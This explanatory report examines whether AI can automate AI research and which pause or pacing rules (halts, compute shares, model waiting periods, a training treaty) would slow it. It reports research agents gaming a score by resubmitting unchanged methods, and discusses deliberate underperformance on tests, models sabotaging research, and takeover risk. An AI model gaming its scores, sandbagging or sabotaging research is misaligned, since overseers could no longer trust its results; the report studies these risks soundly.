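Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but was getting stronger. Two of them, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the loop with a delay, finds that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop has become self-sustaining. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before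 could therefore be true whether or not the loop sustains itself.

Acceleration might also be brief if AI can improve only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts total compute by slightly less than half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as reducing the cost of running a model, and least with redesigning the network itself. If AGI needs a new kind of network, AI may speed up the search for it less than other parts of the research.

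### Experiments with AI researchers

Two experiments from 2026 support this distinction. Both used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, but the agents did very different kinds of research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent could not see the papers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional credit for chips and full internet access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

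The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those the authors had chosen. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided the ideas had failed, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and found many of the same faults the authors did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

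Ruthenis complained of this poor judgment in *A Bear Case*. It would be a serious weakness in a search for the missing idea, because an agent might find the right approach and drop it after one bad test, and a thousand more instances with the same habit might do the same.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were far from borderline, and a repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software gave similar results. Both companies have since released stronger models.

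The Anthropic experiment gave agents a much easier kind of problem. They received a score after each training run of about half an hour and could keep trying for up to two days. 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and Chen and colleagues implemented their ideas faithfully. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

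The comparison gave the agents an advantage. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. The result is still good evidence that agents can do useful research cheaply when they have a reliable score to improve. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

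Agents can also exploit such a score. A monitoring system detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported involved cheating, but a much larger search would need equally careful checks.

Since the same model succeeded in one experiment and failed in the other, the difference probably has more to do with the task than with general ability. The agents did well when a computer could quickly measure their progress, and badly when they had to judge it themselves.

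### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a harder test. More than 600 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős remained unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selects 68 of the most difficult and interesting. To solve one, an AI has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

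Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets, which brought the total solved to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test, so about 11 times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. This wasn't a controlled test of scale, because Epoch AI varied the set-up and spent some of the money on solving the same problems again.

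GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems and in none of its 172 attempts at the others. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, as in the example of the missing idea, the successes would have been spread across many more problems. Running the same model again mostly produced more solutions to problems it could already solve.

A different model, which OpenAI had not released, did much better. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by the end of that month, many of them in OpenAI's manuscripts. So a search that has failed with one generation of models may succeed soon after the next arrives. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from a more capable model and how much from more computing. Epoch AI noted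 in September that companies had disclosed little about the experiments behind their best mathematical results, and a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed.

Many of the 722 manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. A Lean proof shows that the formal statement is true, barring an unlikely bug in Lean. But mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes about ten results OpenAI announced in August. None of those ten had been peer reviewed at the time.

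### Would this help to find a new kind of AI?

The results in mathematics make it harder to argue that AI can only recombine familiar methods. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, mathematicians solved other important problems with related techniques. An AI that can do this might also connect two distant parts of computer science or neuroscience and find a better way for machines to learn.

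Searching for a proof of an open problem also resembles searching for the missing idea in that a proof that almost works doesn't count. The agents in the Anthropic experiment could improve their score a little at a time, but a model working on an Erdős problem may see no sign of success until it has the whole proof.

But an Erdős problem is already stated precisely, and Lean can immediately check whether a model's proof is valid, whereas nobody can state the missing idea in that form. Researchers can specify some of what a new kind of AI should do, such as learning a new game from ten examples instead of ten thousand, and let agents work on that. Cunningham and colleagues think that agents pursuing narrow benchmarks might find such a method by accident, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broad. However, early versions might do badly on every available test, as Byrnes expects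 of brain-like AI, and agents that only follow the score would then abandon the method.

Researchers can eventually test an idea for making AI more capable by training the system and seeing what it does, but they may not have such a test for an idea meant to make AI safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents fail to notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when agents work on a task for days, so safety may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, adding AI researchers would speed up progress toward AGI more than progress toward making it safe.

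For now, people have to choose the questions and judge the results when no automatic check exists, which limits how much the extra instances can help. If that work takes a fifth of the time on each project, automating everything else can make research at most five times as fast, and a 30-year search would still take at least six years. The limit would disappear if models learned to make these judgments well. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

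## What keeps improving while frontier training is paused?

A ban on large training runs would stop developers from training bigger models, but factories would still produce chips, researchers would still look for better methods, and companies would still gather training data. Researchers call the unused chips, methods and data an overhang, because developers could use all of them as soon as the ban ended. The same improvements could also help a smaller or secret project catch up with the companies that had stopped.

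### What a ban leaves running

Chips would keep arriving for years, because companies plan data centres and chip factories long in advance. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that building a data centre takes one to two years, upgrading a chip factory about two, and building a new factory four to five. OpenAI's stock of compute was then growing 2.2-fold a year, and three more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 11. Epoch AI expected this growth to slow even without a ban, since each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. A ban might also deter investors from new projects, but many half-built ones would probably still open.

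A ban on final training runs would barely interrupt research into methods. Such runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to one estimate. A ban would have let the company's experiments continue and freed enough chips to run about 11% more of them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates how quickly AI would improve through better methods alone, without bigger training runs. It combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3. On these figures, a cap on training runs that left research alone would roughly halve the speed of progress rather than pause it. But the 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so progress might fall to a fifth of its old speed or hardly slow down at all.

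Running existing models would also get cheaper. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI cites a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *Price of Progress*, that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. They attributed about a threefold yearly fall to more efficient algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a company could roughly triple the number of instances it runs on the same chips each year.

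Companies would also keep improving their training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that better data accounts for most of the gains that people usually credit to algorithms. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, and they use existing models to write more. They can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute. Copying a frontier model through distillation takes little compute, but it doesn't by itself produce a better model.

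Finally, engineers would build better tools around existing models and train those models further. According to Epoch AI, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that one such improvement usually helps a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. People could use these gains immediately, so the gains would raise the risk during the ban instead of accumulating until it ended.

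### The day the ban ends

Suppose that before a three-year ban, compute was growing 2.2-fold a year and the efficiency of methods was growing threefold. The table multiplies the gains in compute and efficiency to show how much more a developer could put into its first training run after the ban. "Half speed" means that the efficiency of methods grows 1.7-fold a year.

| During the three-year ban | Combined gain | Time the same gain took before the ban |
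|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods continue at full speed | 288-fold | 3 years |
| Chips continue, methods improve at half speed | 55-fold | 2.1 years |
| No new chips, methods improve at full speed | 27-fold | 1.7 years |
| No new chips, methods improve at half speed | 5-fold | 0.9 years |

In the first row, one training run of a few months could bring developers to where they would have been without a ban, but no further. People would have had three more years to prepare, though without seeing any of the models that developers would have built in between.

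### How soon could a smaller project catch up?

If the leading company stops training and a smaller project carries on, better methods will eventually let the smaller project match the leader's model with the compute it has. Carlsmith works this out from a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. A project with 10% of the leader's compute needs a tenfold fall, or 3.3 halvings, which takes a little over two years. With 1% it needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. In general, if the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year and the project has a fraction *f* of the leader's compute, it draws level after

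log(1/*f*) / log(*g*) years.

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how much smaller a model and its training data could become while the model still predicted text equally well. The estimate therefore covers only pretraining, not the later stages of training, which have since become much more important. It has a margin of error of 5 to 14 months, so the 10% project would catch up after 1.4 to 3.9 years.

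Later estimates are mostly higher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the fall at about 3.5-fold a year. They used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute a frontier model needed to reach a given score on their combined scale fell sixfold a year, excluding distilled models. To separate the effect of methods from that of compute, they relied on only three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave central estimates of four-, five- and twentyfold. With the margins of error, the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

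Scher measured catch-up directly by tracking the least compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index between 2023 and 2025. The index is an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by about 60-fold a year in an average weighted by his own judgment. Both figures include gains from distillation and from later stages of training.

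| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Project with 10% draws level after | Project with 1% draws level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

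The 60-fold figure is the least reliable. Scher's results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and newer models may do well partly because developers train them with these benchmarks in mind. One critic attributed the high result to two inefficient early models, but withdrew the claim after Scher removed both and still got 44-fold, with the median unchanged. The critic still called the method unreliable, but predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one of the scores. Scher's own guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

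Scher's figures fit a project copying a paused leader better than the older figures do, because the leader has shown what is possible and the project can learn from its models. They fit less well if the leader keeps outsiders from using those models. The figures also come from years when many companies were training large models and publishing methods, and a ban would reduce both. Once the project catches up, it would have nobody left to copy and would probably improve more slowly.

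All these times are for a project that never gets more chips. If it doubled its compute every year, Carlsmith's 2.2 years would fall to 1.3.

Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and leaving those below 10²² unsupervised. If methods improve threefold a year, then in just over four years the largest unsupervised run would produce as capable a model as the largest permitted run does today. At 16-fold a year, this would take 20 months. A single discovery could shorten that time without warning. The transformer, for example, improved methods by about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

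### Why restricting compute also slows methods

These catch-up times may be much too short, because researchers find methods by running experiments, and small experiments don't always show what will work in large models. A pause that limited compute as well as final training runs would therefore slow the discovery of new methods.

Whitfill and colleagues build a model on this argument. It uses the economists' equation for research, with experimental compute, *E*, in place of researchers:

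d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is again the efficiency of methods, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. Training compute tends to grow in step with experimental compute, so the growth rate of the time horizon becomes proportional to that of compute, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

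If experimental compute stopped growing, methods would still improve, but more and more slowly. Solving the equation for this case shows that after *t* years efficiency has risen by a factor of

(1 + β*gt*)^(1/β),

where *g* is now the growth rate at the moment of the freeze. For halving every eight months, *g* is 1.04. The project with 10% of the leader's compute would then draw level after 4.2 years if β is 0.5 and after 8.7 years if β is 1, even if it could use every method that anyone found.

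The evidence for the model is limited. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models both grew exponentially from about 2018 to 2025, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues also checked two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as they predicted, although it levelled off slightly at the top, and they don't consider the result decisive. Progress may also have been less steady than the model requires, since Ho and colleagues found that it almost doubled in speed from April 2024.

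The gains from better methods may also depend on how much compute is used. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the kind of network they replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Most later innovations gave gains that did not grow with scale, and the ones they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold in total. They estimate that two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, produced 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much apparent progress in methods may therefore come from using a few good ideas in larger and larger training runs.

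If they are right, a cap on training runs would block much of the usual improvement, and a project with 1% of the leader's compute would benefit less from new methods than the leader. But the gains might return when the cap ended, because a method that seemed only slightly better in small runs could be far better in large ones. The 88% figure also extrapolates from tiny models to training runs at least 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI points out that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on scale.

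### What changes when AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits the discovery of methods. Adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference in their main model, so AI can't speed up its own development through better software alone. They say that their results hold only until such an acceleration begins. The model therefore can't show that limits on compute would still work after AI takes over the research.

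In an appendix they add researchers to the model. Using rough estimates for OpenAI, the growth rate of methods becomes

0.95 × (0.33 × growth of experimental compute + 0.67 × growth of research labour),

with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so human hiring hardly affects the result. AI instances could affect it much more. The table applies the same formula to a pause in which experimental compute does not grow at all.

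| Yearly growth of research labour | Yearly improvement in methods | Project with 10% draws level after | Project with 1% draws level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (human hiring) | 1.3-fold | 7.7 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |

Research labour could grow threefold a year without any new chips if AI instances did the research and became three times cheaper to run each year. Tenfold growth would require running costs to fall faster, or the instances to become better researchers as well. With tenfold growth, methods would improve faster during the pause than they did between 2012 and 2023, even with no more compute for experiments.

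These figures are illustrations and probably too high. The formula assumes extra researchers can make up for missing experiments without limit, but Trammell's ceiling on parallel work, or experiments that take months, would hold them back. Epoch AI's essay also expects a shortage of compute to hold back automated research, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in methods within a year at roughly 15%. At that speed, the project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in about ten weeks.

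Automated research also changes which activities a pause has to cover. Letting people use existing models does little to undermine a pause while those models only answer questions and write ordinary software. If the models can do AI research, people could use them to look for methods that make the limits on training useless. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that a halt should come before such models exist, since governments would otherwise have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

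### Does a pause make later progress more dangerous?

Critics of a pause argue that it only delays progress, which then arrives in a more dangerous form. This could happen if chips and methods accumulated throughout the ban, the ban ended for everyone on the same day, and developers raced to use everything they had. Researchers would then face a far more capable model without having studied the ones in between, which is a serious loss if Amodei is right that they learn where the dangers lie by studying each generation. Smaller companies might also have caught up by then, so more competitors would have a reason to hurry.

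A sudden jump does not by itself make a pause worse than no pause. In the three-year example, developers never end up further ahead than they would have been without the pause. The pause does harm overall only if seeing the intermediate models would have been worth more than three extra years of safety research, security work and legislation. That is plausible if research on older models teaches people little about later ones, as Bostrom's case for a late pause suggests, but less so if most of the work still applies to later models.

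The overhang would be much smaller if the pause also covered chip production and large experiments. In the last row of the three-year example, developers regain less than a year of progress. A government could also lift the ban gradually. Carlsmith prefers safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability, and thinks it misleading to imagine one pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Under such standards, a laboratory could use its extra compute for safety, as in Gan's plan to replay development at the original speed. But if a treaty collapsed or a new government suddenly repealed the ban, nobody could manage the release.

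Automated research makes the overhang harder to limit. If research labour grew tenfold a year, the formula above implies that methods would improve about 80-fold during a three-year pause with no new chips. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but a better method, or the missing idea if there is one, could stay hidden in a few files.

Carlsmith still expects that a large group of countries could prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute, if they tightened the limits as methods improved. He expects safety research to gain the most in those years. He thinks a pause lasting decades could fail because research into methods is hard to restrict.

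## Which rules would slow automated AI research, and by how much?

Most proposals for slowing automated research would limit one of three things: how much compute a company uses for research, which models its researchers use, or how large its training runs are. Inspectors can check all three, whereas they can't see ideas. Other proposals would ban some kinds of research outright, or set a maximum level of risk and let companies decide how to stay below it.

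The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives the US government four options:

- order a halt to all improvement of frontier models
- make companies spend minimum shares of their compute on outside customers and on published safety research
- allow only older models to do AI research
- set a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe that each company may create in a month

The group would start with the halt, which needs almost no preparation, and then move to rules that are harder to carry out but work better if carried out well. It would use the minimum shares or the age limit, but not both.

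### A halt

The government could enforce a halt by requiring companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any spare chips idle. Auditors would need little judgment, because any training or internal research on those chips would break the rule. Companies would keep their income from existing models, and the delay would last as long as the rule stayed in place.

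Some progress would continue. Engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data and store it for later. Both would add to the overhang. Safety research that needs compute would stop unless the government made an exception. If it did, companies could try to pass off other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project treats the halt as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

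### Limits on research compute

Under the second option, a company might have to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable.

Auditors would need to see how the company uses its chips and who its customers are. A company could cheat by selling computing time to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. It thinks whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce the shares if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with the same access as employees. AI systems could do some of the auditing without leaking trade secrets, because the auditors could wipe an instance's memory afterwards.

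The government would also measure whether capabilities were rising more slowly, and adjust the shares if they were not. This would give companies a reason to make their models underperform on tests. Auditors could look for hidden ability by training a model further on AI research tasks, and could have AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested a different measure, perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI measured it on base models, which have been through pretraining only, so it would miss improvements from later training.

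Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would replace the two minimums with one maximum. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and no more than 15% of compute could go to capability research. They illustrate a looser limit with a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something that lasts longer. Rules of this kind would use up part of the US lead over China but probably not all of it, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

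A limit on the percentage of compute that a company spends on capability research weakens as the company buys more chips. If a company cut that share from 64% to 15%, and its total compute grew 2.2-fold a year, it would be using as much compute for capability research as before in less than two years. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, but companies would fight harder against it as their stock of chips grew.

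### Why a fixed share buys most of its time early

Another drawback of fixed shares, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges, is that most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is least valuable.

Gan's model of the takeoff shows why. At full speed, with half the laboratory's compute going to capabilities, the takeoff lasts 18 months. If the 70% and 25% minimums apply from the beginning, the laboratory can use only 5% of its compute for capabilities, but the AI Futures Project assumes that its safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% would. With this effective share of 10%, Gan's equation gives a takeoff of about 28 months, ten more than at full speed. More than nine of the added months come in the first half of the climb to superhuman AI. The second half takes three months at full speed and less than four under the minimums.

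At any given level of capability and total compute, the rule makes research less than half as fast. But by the second half of the rise in capability, AI is speeding up its own development so much that the remaining progress takes little time, and slowing it adds only a short delay. The laboratory's total compute has also grown by then, so 10% of it supports far more research than it did at the start.

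This is the wrong pattern if most of the danger comes late, as it does in Gan's model. Late months are also more useful because people would have more capable AI to help with safety research. A regulator could reduce the share for capabilities as AI improved, but would need a reliable measure of improvement. The one advantage of early months is that companies can strengthen their security before they have a model that other countries badly want to steal.

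### Making the newest models wait

A rule that allows only older models to do AI research would slow progress most late in a takeoff. The AI Futures Project suggested a minimum age of nine months. While progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is almost as useful as the newest one, but near the end of Gan's takeoff it would be far worse. People who doubt that automated research will speed up progress much might accept the rule, because it would have little effect if they were right.

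The age limit would also give outsiders time to discover what a new model can do, because companies could sell it to the public before they could use it for their own research. And if the model were capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to share its goals, the limit would delay its chance to do so.

Amodei proposes a shorter waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified government agency could increase substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Model, his group's simulation of AI progress. The table lists his median estimates alongside the rougher one for a compute cap.

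| Rule | What it delays | Estimated delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion" | About 1 year | Rough estimate by Larsen and Dean |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | AI Futures Model |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | AI Futures Model |
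| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | AI Futures Model |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | AI Futures Model |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | AI Futures Model |

Full automation of AI research here means AI that matches top human experts at that work. The medians come from wide ranges and the model's inputs are judgments, so the figures are better for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

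A wait of 60 to 90 days can delay a distant milestone by more than 90 days because it applies to each new generation of AI. Three 90-day waits would add nine months if each generation helped to build the next and research stopped during each wait. The estimates are lower because people and older models would keep working.

#### How companies could get round a waiting period

Auditors would have to read records of a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research, which would often be unclear. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. This work improves future models, though it doesn't look like a machine designing its successor.

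A company could also release many small improvements, each too minor to count as "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland's estimates assume that the wait would cover every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. If the rule applied only to a company's own models, its researchers could use a competitor's latest product.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that outsiders can't check either of Anthropic's voluntary measures, because nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the run begin. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, since the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its stronger criticism is of the 14-day wait, which exempts safety work and lets Anthropic decide which work qualifies. The embedded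 evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every frontier company could check both measures if they had the power to publish what they found.

#### Why postponing one training run does so little

Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week delay to matter much less than its 14-day wait, because research continues while the training run is delayed. If a company's compute grows 2.2-fold a year and the efficiency of its methods grows threefold, six weeks of both gains have the same effect as about 24% more compute under the old methods. Because the delayed run starts with more chips and better methods, it produces nearly the model the company would have had by then anyway. Its existing models continue to write code and run experiments throughout the delay. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research.

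Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates this delay. Even if the true delay were three times as long, it would be little more than a week. The six weeks may help more with security, one of Anthropic's reasons for waiting, because the company can use them to protect its next model against theft.

#### Compute caps and waiting periods together

A compute cap would slow AI research most early on and a waiting period would slow it most later, so a government might want both. Lifland and Dean (2026) reach this conclusion in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, setting politics aside. They also consider a freeze, which would ban models above a fixed level of capability from AI research, however old they were. A freeze would not loosen with time as a waiting period does, but regulators would have to measure capability accurately. If a government could adopt only one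 policy, Lifland and Dean think a compute cap would be about as good as a waiting period or a freeze, or slightly better. They consider the choice close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is politically easier.

### Separating safety research from capability research

Almost every proposal tries to protect safety research, which may be the hardest part to design because much of that research also makes AI more capable. For example, a method that stops agents from cheating on tests also makes them better researchers, because people can trust more of their results. Better monitoring lets a company hand over more work to AI with less human checking. Companies understand their own research better than a regulator can, so they could describe a project that serves both purposes in whichever way the rules favoured.

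The overlap between safety and capabilities research could cancel most of a rule's effect. The table uses Gan's takeoff and the 70% and 25% minimums again to show how the delay shrinks as more of the safety research feeds into capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that a fifth of it does.

| Part of safety compute that in effect improves capabilities | Effective share of compute for capabilities | Delay to the end of the takeoff |
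|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15 months |
| A fifth | 10% | 10 months |
| Half | 17.5% | 6 months |
| All | 30% | 3 months |

Nobody has measured this overlap, and companies would have a reason to increase it. Under the rule, safety compute would be the only large supply they could still use for research, so they would prefer safety projects that also improved their models.

#### Publishing everything

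The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would be paying for work that every competitor could use, so it would have little reason to do it. The rule would also make auditing easier, because the auditor would check that the company had published each project rather than decide whether the project was really about safety.

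Requiring safety researchers to publish whatever they use makes their research less useful. To find out how a frontier model might go wrong, they often need to work with the company's real training code and secret methods. If they have to publish these, the company may give them older or simpler systems instead, and their results may not apply to the frontier model.

As a compromise, the group would start with a minimum of about 5%, small enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities. Companies would publish results and most code, with some exceptions set in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure companies published any progress on capabilities. If this arrangement produced useful safety research without much capability research, the government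 would raise the minimum to about 25%.

Requiring companies to publish their research removes their private advantage but doesn't prevent the progress. If safety researchers discover a cheaper way to train models, every developer gets it, including those in countries without the rule. The AI Futures Project is therefore wary of the United States being the only country to publish all its AI research, so its domestic plan covers only safety work.

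Another approach, which it considers competitive, keeps the research private. Auditors would confirm that each project was about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by applying any capability insights to its frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum to allow for those gains. This would let researchers use real systems, but auditors would have to make the judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

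#### Should safety researchers get the newest models?

Waiting periods raise the same problem. If safety work is exempt, as it is at Anthropic, a company can use its newest model for alignment research from the day training finishes, and some of that research will help the company build its next model. Without an exemption, safety researchers have to use older models just when they urgently need to understand a new, more capable one.

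The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they proved too easy to abuse. It also suggests combining the age limit with the published safety minimum and banning safety research on the rest of the company's compute. Auditors could then tell safety research from other work by which chips it ran on. This would be much easier to enforce, but safety researchers would have to publish even work they had good reason to keep private, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards.

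### Banning the research itself

Limits on compute may leave a lot of useful research possible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and its results cast doubt on whether compute caps alone would be enough. But among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. If that continues, comparable discoveries will need 32 times as much compute in five years, and a fixed cap will become steadily more restrictive.

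Barnett also helped to write the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which restricts research as well as training. It would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce. The second kind might include a method for training large models on small groups of chips in many buildings, since inspectors could then no longer find a training run by looking for a large data centre.

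The treaty's limit on chips supports its limits on training. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, together they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² calculations, the level at which a training run needs approval. They would take about five years to reach 10²⁴, the level above which the treaty bans training. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, two models from 2025, took roughly 4 and 5 times that many calculations, so developers could no longer train models of that scale.

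The research ban would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Automated research could weaken this, because a few people with thousands of AI instances would not need many colleagues who might report them. But the instances would need chips, and inspectors at a monitored data centre could read records of the instances' work. Small experiments on unmonitored chips would be the hardest to catch, especially if AGI depends on an idea that researchers can test with little compute, as Byrnes fears.

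There is no modelled estimate of how long the treaty would delay AI research. It would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. They accept that it would sacrifice benefits from better AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections.

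### Thresholds that trigger a slowdown

In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes slowing automated AI research only if it becomes dangerous. Officials would identify which kinds could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move researchers and compute to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or protecting society against AI-enabled attacks.

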